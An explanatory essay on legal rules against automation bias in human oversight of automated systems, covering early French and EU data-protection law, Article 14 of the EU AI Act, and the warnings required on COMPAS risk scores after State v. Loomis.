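# Legal Human-Oversight Requirements That Target Automation Bias

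## Automation bias and why the law addresses it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when the evidence does not justify it. It predates the present wave of artificial intelligence, and psychologists documented it in aviation long before lawyers took an interest. It matters in law because several laws rely on human oversight, in which an organisation assigns a person to monitor an automated system and to correct or stop it where needed. These laws assume that this person, the overseer, will notice when the system is wrong and depart from its output (an override). An overseer who follows the system regardless provides little real protection. Some legislatures and courts have therefore written rules aimed at automation bias itself, but they disagree about what those rules should require.

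A benefits office might, for example, run its claims through fraud-detection software. The software flags a claimant because her declared income does not match the tax record. Her file contains a letter from her employer explaining that the payroll department entered a back payment in the wrong month, but the officer suspends her payments without reading it. This is automation bias because the officer followed the flag and overlooked available evidence against it. If the file had contained no such evidence, accepting the flag would have been a reasonable mistake, so agreement with a wrong output does not by itself prove bias.

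Suspending the payments is an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The same officer would make one if the software missed an underpayment and the officer, seeing no flag, never looked. Omissions are probably harder for the law to address, since there is no output to override and often no decision to contest.

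These definitions come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA that also measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates did simulated flight tasks in which they used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 among students working without it. The aid also gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

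The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were right when the true figure was 94%. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. Students in a flight simulation are very different from officials deciding claims, and the joystick task was there to keep the students busy. Still, experience may not be much of a remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature on automation complacency, a closely related lapse in monitoring that appears when people juggle several tasks. They found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

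The opposite failing is under-reliance, also called algorithm aversion: rejecting or discounting an automated output that is correct. A benefits officer embarrassed a few times by the software's mistakes may start to dismiss its flags, including the correct ones. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *AI bias*, point out that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it remains more accurate than they are. They add that some distrust is warranted, for instance when officials have evidence that a tool performs badly. A law against automation bias can push people into under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn of such overcorrection and observe that it harms both the organisation using the system and the people subject to its decisions. In the NASA experiment, a warning that made the students ignore the aid altogether would presumably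 have eliminated the five-point advantage the aid gave them.

### What the human is there to do

Lawmakers have had at least three reasons for placing a person over automated decisions, and automation bias undermines each in a different way.

The simplest reason to require human oversight is that a person can catch a machine's mistakes, some of which are obvious to anyone who reads the file. This works only if the overseer's judgement is to some degree independent of the system's. Otherwise the second check repeats the first, and the organisation may be worse off than if it had never claimed to have a second check, because having an overseer gives it a reason not to build other checks.

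A second reason is dignity. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, an early analysis of the European rules, traces them partly to the idea that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that an institution excludes them when it decides on the basis of their data profile. Bygrave thinks that merely being judged by a machine could, in some circumstances, injure a person's integrity. On this view, automation bias does harm even when the output is accurate, because nobody weighed the letter the claimant sent. Solove and Matsumi (2024) describe a subtler version of the problem. When organisations combine machine and human decision-making, people pay more attention to what the machine can quantify and less to the moral questions in the case. For example, an officer might read the claimant's letter but consider only whether it changes the score.

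Automation bias also weakens accountability. An official should be able to give reasons for a public decision and answer for them, but automation bias can leave the official signing a decision that the software made. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) argues that officials who trust computers too much in effect abdicate part of their discretion. Administrative law already has names for this kind of failure. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga suggest that an official who defers too readily may be fettering a discretion that statute requires the official to exercise, or delegating it to something with no authority to hold it. According to Kazim and Tomlinson, courts have yet to apply these principles to automation bias.

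None of this shows that a human decision is better than an automated one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) reports that Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reviewed the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found that several faults attributed to machine learning also affect human decision-makers. One of these is opacity, and Huq questions whether there is any "transparency gap" at all. If that is right, the case for an overseer has to rest on what that person adds to the decision rather than on their mere presence, and automation bias takes away what they add.

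### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

The legal idea is nearly fifty years old. In early 1974, the French press and public reacted angrily to government computing projects, including SAFARI, a plan to use a single identifier for each person across all public files. The *Rapport Tricot* (1975), the report of an official commission, described this background. A 1976 government bill then provided that no judicial or administrative decision assessing human conduct could be based solely on automated processing.

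Parliament made two changes to the bill, which appear in the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), which became law in 1978. It extended the rule to private decisions, so that neither an administrative nor a private decision could rest only on an automated profile of the person. For courts, it removed the word "only", so a judicial decision could not rest on such a profile even in part. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning used in automated processing when its results were invoked against them.

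That one word matters for automation bias. A judge who may not use the profile cannot defer to it, but an official who may use it, so long as it is not the sole basis for the decision, can defer to it and still comply by adding a signature. French legislators had some sense of this danger. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reports that a parliamentary paper of 1977 accepted that human decisions are fallible but expressed concern about a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The 1977 paper also cited the "crime coefficients" then appearing in the United States.

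The European Commission borrowed the French rule when it proposed a data protection directive in 1990, and explained it more fully in 1992 in a passage that both Bygrave and Djeffal quote. The Commission wrote that the output of sophisticated software has an apparently objective character "to which a human decision-maker may attach too much weight", and so abdicate responsibility. This is a fair description of automation bias, although the Commission did not use the term and treated it as a future problem.

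The resulting rule was Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or other significant effects on them and was "based solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, each subject to safeguards for the person concerned. Very few countries had a similar rule before the Directive, which required every member state to have one.

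The Commission feared that people would give the machine too much weight, yet Article 15, read literally, applied only where no human took part. Bygrave addressed this by reading "solely" in a relative sense. A decision formally ascribed to a person would still be solely automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before adopting it, because nobody would then have really influenced the outcome. On this reading, the benefits officer's suspension might well fall under Article 15. Bygrave noted, however, that someone who successfully invoked the right could make the organisation review the criteria behind its decision but not change them.

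The same difficulty returned when the EU replaced the Directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. In 2014 the European Parliament had voted for a version that covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment, with an explanation. That version would have covered many decisions in which the overseer merely goes along with the output. Djeffal recounts that it did not survive the negotiations, and Article 22 of the GDPR kept "solely". Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, accordingly treat the 1995 provision as its predecessor. In September 2014 France's Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, had proposed to settle the matter by confirming that human intervention must be real and not merely formal, according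 to a question put to the government in the Assemblée nationale. How much human involvement is enough remains the central question under Article 22.

American law came to address automation bias through the criminal courts, roughly the setting in which French legislators had anticipated the problem in 1977. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk assessment tool, which uses statistics to score how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, provided that written cautions accompanied the score.

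The term "automation bias" entered EU legislation through the article on human oversight in the Commission's AI Act proposal of 21 April 2021. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other. The drafting history contains little explanation for including the term. The fullest account they found is an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and that keeping a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case. Parliament asked for training, meaningful oversight and safety by design.

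### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is an organisation or person using the system under its own authority in a professional setting. In the benefits example, the software company is the provider, the agency is the deployer, and the officer is an overseer whom the agency has assigned. The division matters because each party controls some of the causes of automation bias. The company designs the screen that shows the flag, and the agency decides how many files the officer must close in a day.

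The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the product-safety legislation listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists areas that affect fundamental rights, including education, credit scoring, asylum, criminal proceedings and public services. The Commission estimated that between 5% and 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. A provider can remove an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it judges for itself that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The classification does not depend on how strongly a system's design invites people to defer to it, a gap that Laux and Ruschemeier criticise.

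### Four positions and what divides them

Four positions on automation bias have emerged from these laws and the criticism of them. The first is that the law should make overseers aware of the bias so that they can guard against it. The second is that organisations must choose capable overseers and give them the training, time and authority to disagree with the machine. The third, which is stricter, is that a human must play a real part in the decision, and that the decision otherwise counts as solely automated. The fourth and most sceptical is that the law should stop treating overseers as the main safeguard and make institutions justify using the system at all.

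The choice between them depends on four disputed questions. The first is how often officials over-rely on automated advice in their actual work, as opposed to ignoring it. The second is whether warnings and training change the behaviour of officials who over-rely. Without evidence that they do, the case for the first two positions is much weaker. The third is how to prove a breach of any rule about what an overseer thinks, since a regulator may be unable to tell careful agreement from careless agreement. The fourth is whether the overseer, the deployer, the provider or the claimant should bear the loss when the overseer fails.

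## The duty to make overseers aware: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most prominent attempt to deal with automation bias by making overseers aware of it. It places its duties on the provider, so in the benefits example the software company has to comply before the agency receives the software. Awareness is only one item in the article, and the rest sets a more demanding aim. Much of the dispute over the awareness duty is about how far this aim should shape that duty.

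### What the article requires

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The wording as of 27 July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, expressly includes human-machine interface tools, such as the screens, alerts and controls an overseer uses. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

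These include risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Over-reliance could sometimes meet this definition. If the software company sells its flag as a prompt for further investigation, and officers treat it as a finding of fraud, they are arguably misusing the system in a way the company should have expected.

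Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider must use one or both of two types of measure. It can build a measure into the system, for example by displaying the employer's letter beside the flag, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second officer review every suspension. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the measures in the instructions for use.

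Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong (point (a)), and to interpret its output correctly (point (c)). They must also be able to override the output or not use the system at all (point (d)), and to halt it safely, for instance with a stop button (point (e)).

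Under point (b), the awareness duty, overseers must be able to keep in mind that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. This applies in particular to high-risk systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions made by people. The benefits software is one such system, since it flags claims and leaves the decision to the officer.

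The definition in point (b) differs slightly from the one psychologists use. Under point (b), an officer who approves every flag unread is "automatically relying" on the software even when the flags are right and nothing in the files contradicts them. Laux and Ruschemeier call the definition legally expedient but scientifically simplified. Unlike the neighbouring points, point (b) concerns the overseer's knowledge of her own mind, and the other abilities partly depend on that knowledge. An officer who has full power to override flags will rarely do so if it never occurs to her that she might be trusting them too much.

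All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider may therefore do less for a system whose errors are minor, but the Act does not specify how much less.

### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing features such as their faces with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log who verified the match.

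This rule does not depend on what anyone is aware of. The provider's measures must "ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match, whereas paragraph 4 only requires that overseers be "enabled" to do certain things. A second reviewer also gives some protection if the first defers to the machine, but this depends heavily on the two checking the match "separately". A second officer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may go along with it because of the colleague's decision as well as the machine's.

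The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to a wrongful arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the extra check for some of the people who most need it. But the exception requires a basis in law, so a police force cannot decide on its own that a second reviewer is too expensive, and the rest of Article 14, including the awareness duty, still applies.

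### The case for an awareness duty

Unlike many oversight rules, Article 14 does not assume that an overseer will catch the system's mistakes. It lists awareness of automation bias separately from the power to override, which makes it harder for a provider to defend a dangerous system on the grounds that someone could have stopped it. The provider has to consider how an overseer is likely to behave, including the risk that after reviewing forty correct flags in a row, she may accept the forty-first without checking it.

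The duty also covers the design of the interface before the system goes on sale. This is probably its greatest practical advantage, because one change to the software affects every agency that buys it, while a training course reaches only the people who attend. Many students in the NASA experiment followed the faulty aid even though they had accurate gauges in front of them, so it may matter which source of information a screen makes easier to consult. A company could, for example, show the claimant's documents before the flag, or require the officer to record a provisional view before seeing the flag.

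Trying to correct a bias through working conditions and design has some precedent. Laux and Ruschemeier point to proposals, especially in the United States, for reducing implicit racial and gender bias in court. These include reminding decision-makers in their work interface that they are fallible, slowing the pace of decisions, designing interfaces that avoid provoking frustration, and keeping records that could reveal a pattern of bias across many cases. Laux and Ruschemeier caution that automation bias is mainly a problem of attention rather than of social attitudes, so a measure that works against one kind of bias may do little against the other.

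Article 14 does not prescribe how to make overseers aware of automation bias. Psychologists are still working out what causes the bias in people who use AI, so a detailed statutory list of remedies could soon be out of date. It could also be wrong for many of the systems it covered, which range from hiring software to medical devices. Laux and Ruschemeier, who criticise much else in Article 14, agree that prescribing specific measures in advance for every use would risk missing important features of the context. The Act can instead rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that specialists can revise as the evidence changes.

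### A bias named without an explanation

This openness causes more trouble because legislators did not explain what they wanted. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 mentioned the Council's conclusions from October 2020, in which the member states' governments called for greater efforts against bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found that this discussion stayed largely generic. Two of the draft's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) also discussed bias but gave no example of automation bias.

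The European Parliament's opinion described the danger more specifically, citing experiments showing that misplaced confidence can give an AI system more autonomy than its designers intended, so that a tool meant to support decisions comes closer to making them. People then lose opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. This loss is a reason to worry about automation bias even when a system is nearly always right, because a benefits officer who has followed correct flags for five years may no longer be able to spot a wrong one. The recitals of the final Act do not contain this explanation.

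Courts will find little help elsewhere in EU law either. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no other EU duty to make people aware that they are prone to a cognitive bias. They also find it somewhat arbitrary that the Act names only automation bias. Overseers may be just as prone to confirmation bias, noticing mainly the evidence that supports what they already believe, and in some jobs that could be the larger problem.

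They do suggest a possible reason for the choice. Legislators may have been willing to tolerate human error as long as it did not transfer the power to decide from a person to a machine. An officer who wrongly rejects a flag has still made the decision herself. This reasoning fits the concern with dignity and responsibility throughout the older European rules, although nothing in the drafting history confirms that anyone had it in mind.

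### The provider has the duty and the deployer has the office

Any automation bias would occur at the agency where the overseer works. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes from the psychological literature, including tiredness, lack of conscientiousness, accountability for the outcome, training, the interface, workload, the complexity of the task and the social environment. The agency controls many of these, but Article 14 mentions automation bias only in a duty that falls on the software company.

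This allocation comes from EU product safety law, which puts most duties on whoever makes the product. Legislators discussed giving deployers a significant share of responsibility for oversight, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this. The consequences could be serious. If the agency expects each officer to close sixty files a day, the officer will not have time to read the employer's letter, however well the company designs the screen.

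Paragraph 3 partly reduces this mismatch by allowing the provider to identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The company could state in its instructions how many flagged files one officer can properly review in a day, though it has little commercial reason to tell customers that its product needs more staff than they hoped. Article 9, on risk management, also helps a little. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so the company does not have to manage the agency's staffing. But it also requires the provider to consider the context in which people will presumably use the system, which means that a company that knows benefits offices are busy should design for busy officers.

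Article 26(2) requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias insofar as they control its causes. They consider this reading plausible. It seems sensible, but a deployer could fairly reply that legislators named the bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26.

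### Notice or effect

Suppose the software company adds a banner reading "This system can make mistakes. Do not rely on it automatically." Officers see it every morning and soon stop noticing it. Has the company complied with Article 14?

On the narrowest reading, the company has complied, because it gave overseers the information they needed to be aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a simple notification requirement like this. A stricter reading would require that the officers were in fact aware of the bias when they made their decisions. The strictest would require that the company's measures made automation bias less likely, which is the reading Laux and Ruschemeier favour.

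They mainly argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that this requirement would be meaningless if providers never found out whether their measures work. Paragraph 4 supports them, since it presents the five abilities as a means of implementing the paragraphs before it. Article 9 does too. It requires providers to reduce risks through design first, as far as technically feasible, so a company that starts with the banner has skipped the design work. Providers must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and also provide information and, where appropriate, training.

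Point (b) is weakly worded. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but does not require providers to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that this wording may reflect the state of the science, in which the causes of the bias and its remedies are still uncertain. A breach can also lead to a substantial fine, and providers could reasonably object to being fined for failing to reduce the bias when nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

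If the agency halves its officers' caseload, their automation bias may also fall even if they learn nothing about it. But the banner may teach every officer what automation bias is without changing any decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act unnecessarily limits the range of remedies by focusing on awareness.

The strictest reading best fits the article's purpose, but it is hard to defend as a guarantee of results. A more workable version would require the provider to choose measures with some evidence behind them, test them on people like the eventual overseers, and change them if they fail. Laux and Ruschemeier ultimately propose something similar. They want proportionate interventions based on current research, required through a clause in the harmonised standards that refers to the "state of research" on automation bias or, preferably, on human-AI interaction generally.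 Testing every oversight arrangement experimentally would be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standard-setters would impose the cost, and offer a checklist verified by psychologists as an alternative.

Such a clause would add to the Act. Article 8 already requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, but only "on AI and AI-related technologies", which does not obviously cover research on why an officer stops reading files.

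### An incentive to encourage overriding

Point (b) mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a provider worried about a fine has a reason to make overseers too suspicious of the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that a provider could do this by attaching expressions of doubt to the system's outputs. This would reduce the provider's risk of a fine, but other people would bear the harm caused by overseers' excessive distrust.

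Suppose, for example, that the benefits software flags 1,000 claims, 900 of them rightly and 100 wrongly. Officers who follow every flag will wrongly suspend 100 people's benefits. The company then redesigns the screen to stress that the software can be wrong, and officers reject 300 flags, 80 of them wrong and 220 right. Wrongful suspensions fall to 20, but 220 improper payments continue. The redesign looks like a success if judged only by point (b), even though the total number of errors has risen from 100 to 240.

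Whether a duty aimed only at over-reliance does good depends on which error does more harm, and Article 14(4)(b) does not distinguish between cases on that basis. One wrongful suspension of benefits could easily be worse than several missed overpayments, because the person may be unable to pay the rent, whereas the agency can try to recover an overpayment later. But when a system raises an alarm about a patient, the more dangerous mistake is to dismiss a correct alarm.

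Laux and Ruschemeier mention a better approach, in which the provider anticipates both over-reliance and under-reliance and designs the system to minimise the expected loss from errors. They note that this would go beyond the wording of point (b), but other parts of Article 14 give it some support. An overseer who dismisses a correct alarm has arguably not interpreted the output correctly, as point (c) envisages, and paragraph 2 is about minimising risk, however it arises. Still, because the article names over-reliance and leaves under-reliance to be inferred, compliance departments will naturally focus on over-reliance.

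### Systems that escape the duty

Under Article 6(3), a provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category, and therefore out of Article 14, only if it concludes that the system meets at least one of four conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier concentrate on the third, which covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment, "without proper human review".

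The exemption treats proper human review as a safeguard, but automation bias is a reason to doubt that the review will be proper. An officer might approve a claim after reading the whole file, and a program that compares her decisions with earlier ones might then mark the approval as unusual. The program only supports her, and she is free to ignore it, but she may well reverse a sound decision because the program flagged it. The awareness duty might have improved her review, but it does not apply once the exemption does.

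Laux and Ruschemeier add that no authority reviews the provider's assessment before the system goes on the market, and that the criteria set no standard for the person who makes the decision. They propose requiring the self-assessment, which the provider would still conduct, to refer expressly to point (b), so that a provider could claim the exemption only after checking the safeguards against automation bias. They consider this legally and logically consistent but leave open whether it would reduce the risk enough.

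The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines narrow the gap somewhat. Under them, human involvement does not change a system's classification, because it cannot change the system's intended purpose or area of use. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if a human resources manager approves the final hire. The exemption is also unavailable for systems that profile people, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes. Software that scores individual claimants for fraud would therefore probably remain subject to Article 14.

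The exemption still covers simpler tools, which people may trust without thinking of them as making judgements. Another of its four conditions covers preparatory tasks. A provider might claim it for a program that summarises claimants' correspondence. If the summary leaves out the payroll error, the officer who relies on it won't know there was anything to check. A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment beforehand and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law formally called Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, kept these duties but reduced the information that the provider has to register.

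### When the duty will apply

The same regulation postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that member states had not yet set up. The dates now depend on the kind of system and when it reached the market.

| System | When Article 14 applies |
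|---|---|
| New Annex III systems, such as those for hiring, credit or public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other existing systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A system counts as "existing" if it was on the market or in service before the relevant date in the first two rows. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can go on selling units of the same type and model without complying, as long as the design stays the same. A benefits agency that already uses fraud-detection software may therefore go without the protections of Article 14 until August 2030. A private employer's hiring software could remain outside them indefinitely if nobody significantly redesigns it. This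 gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements to an old interface, since such a change could bring the whole system under the Act.

The duty may also become narrower for products. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where certain product legislation gives equivalent or higher protection and the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Much will depend on how it judges equivalence. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right that no other EU law requires making anyone aware of a cognitive bias, product legislation is unlikely to contain a direct equivalent of point (b). The Commission could still find that general rules on safe and usable design protect people equally well.

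The amending regulation removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery legislation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements could include the awareness duty in a different form.

Providers preparing to comply have little official guidance on what awareness means. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it concerns quality management rather than oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interpret Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, and leave compliance with the high-risk requirements to later guidelines. The amending regulation directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8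 to 15 but sets no deadline for them.

Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has devoted its *Human oversight guideline* to Article 14. Neither this guideline nor any future one from the Commission can settle whether a banner is enough, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since the duty does not yet apply to any system, a ruling on point (b) is probably several years away.

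## Court-ordered warnings about risk scores after State v. Loomis

Article 14 leaves the wording of any warning to the provider, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote one itself in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The ruling allows judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, but requires a written list of the tool's weaknesses to accompany it. A judge is far more independent than a benefits officer and has to give reasons that an appeal court can review, so a courtroom should be one of the better places to try using a written warning to counteract automation bias.

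### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under Wisconsin's "read-in" procedure the judge could still consider them.

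A corrections officer then prepared a presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender, and attached a risk assessment from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

The report already contained a warning to the judge that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless presented the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment. He imposed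 six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Horne cited the score when deciding between prison and probation, although he had a written statement that it was not meant for that decision. This shows how easily a judge can use a score in a decision that its instructions exclude. It does not prove automation bias, since he had other grounds and may well have reached the same result without COMPAS.

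Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. He was entitled to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not check how Northpointe had calculated his risk because the company treated its method as a trade secret. He was also entitled to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS compares a defendant with a group. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that judges did not know whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his gender into account.

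The court rejected all of these claims. It reasoned that Loomis could check much of the information behind the score, because the report listed 21 questions and answers, including his twelve arrests. The sentence was still an individual one as long as the score did not determine it. The court also reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both, and it found no proof that Horne had relied on gender. The answer about accuracy is the least convincing, because a defendant who confirms that he has twelve arrests still cannot tell whether they should produce a score of nine or six.

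### The cautions and the limits

Under the ruling, any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must give the judge these five cautions:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- COMPAS uses group data, so it can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The corrections department acknowledges, for example, that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score even with no violent offence on record.
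- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study testing its predictions on a Wisconsin population. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing. It was meant to help the corrections department with decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

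The court also barred judges from using the score to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The court reasoned that COMPAS predicts reoffending and identifies treatment needs, while a sentence also has purposes such as retribution, which a forecast cannot measure. Judges may still consider the score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether supervision would be safe, and setting the conditions of probation.

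These limits are hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help decide whether a defendant can be supervised safely, but not to determine whether he goes to prison. For a defendant like Loomis, who will go to prison unless the judge thinks supervision would be safe, these two questions are nearly the same. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a concurring opinion. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, by weighing it along with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, by depending on it for the sentence. The distinction is sensible, but a judge affected by automation bias may sincerely believe she is only considering a score that she in fact depends on.

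The court upheld Loomis's sentence even though Horne had never seen the five cautions. It found that he knew the score's limits from the presentence report and had given the score little or no weight. It also accepted his later statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. That statement is weak evidence because people often misjudge what has influenced them. The NASA students, for example, deferred to an aid that they underrated. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017, which left other states free to take their own approach.

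### Why warn judges instead of banning the score

The Wisconsin court wanted judges to have more information at sentencing and had reasons to distrust decisions made without it. It observed that judges and corrections officers had often relied on intuition or standard practice to decide matters such as treatment and the length of supervision. Risk scores can also help defendants. The American Bar Association had warned that placing low-risk offenders with higher-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend. A low score gives a judge a reason to keep someone out of prison, a benefit that a ban on risk scores would remove along with their danger.

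A warning also leaves the decision with the judge. The corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not capture. Northpointe's guide encouraged staff to override the assessment when appropriate, and the court expected judges to use the same discretion. On this view, the cautions give judges, who can already depart from the score, reasons to consider doing so.

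The warning also costs little, because officers already prepare presentence reports and adding a page of standard text requires no new staff or software redesign. It may be more useful to the defence than to the judge. A lawyer who can't afford an expert can point to a list of weaknesses that the state's highest court has endorsed, which the judge will find harder to dismiss as one side's argument.

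### What the cautions leave out

Freeman (2016) soon complained in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had offered only a series of "warning labels". A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), gave more detailed objections and concluded that the warnings were unlikely to make judges meaningfully sceptical of the scores.

The cautions do not include the size of the errors. A judge learns that some studies "have raised questions" about race, but not which studies or what they found. The Harvard comment cites an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, in which black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were wrongly labelled as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Knowing the figure and the dispute would give a judge some basis for deciding how much to discount a score. Without either, she cannot tell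 whether to treat a score of eight as a seven or disregard it. As the comment concedes, she might also discount the score too much and fail to recognise a low-risk offender, so under-reliance is a risk here, as it is under Article 14.

The secrecy of the method makes this worse, because a suspicious judge has no way to follow up. According to the Harvard comment, most judges would be unlikely to understand the tool in any case. In a concurring opinion that supports this view, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. It was therefore asking trial judges to make allowances for a tool that it had struggled to understand.

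Judges also work in a system that encourages them to use these scores. Some states require risk assessments at sentencing, and the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws, endorses the practice. The Harvard comment also describes anchoring, in which people shift their judgement towards a number they have seen, even when it is weak evidence. A judge who would have chosen three years might choose four after seeing a high score, without noticing its effect. Written cautions have to counteract both this encouragement and anchoring, so the comment prefers stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods or restricting their use until researchers have studied them further.

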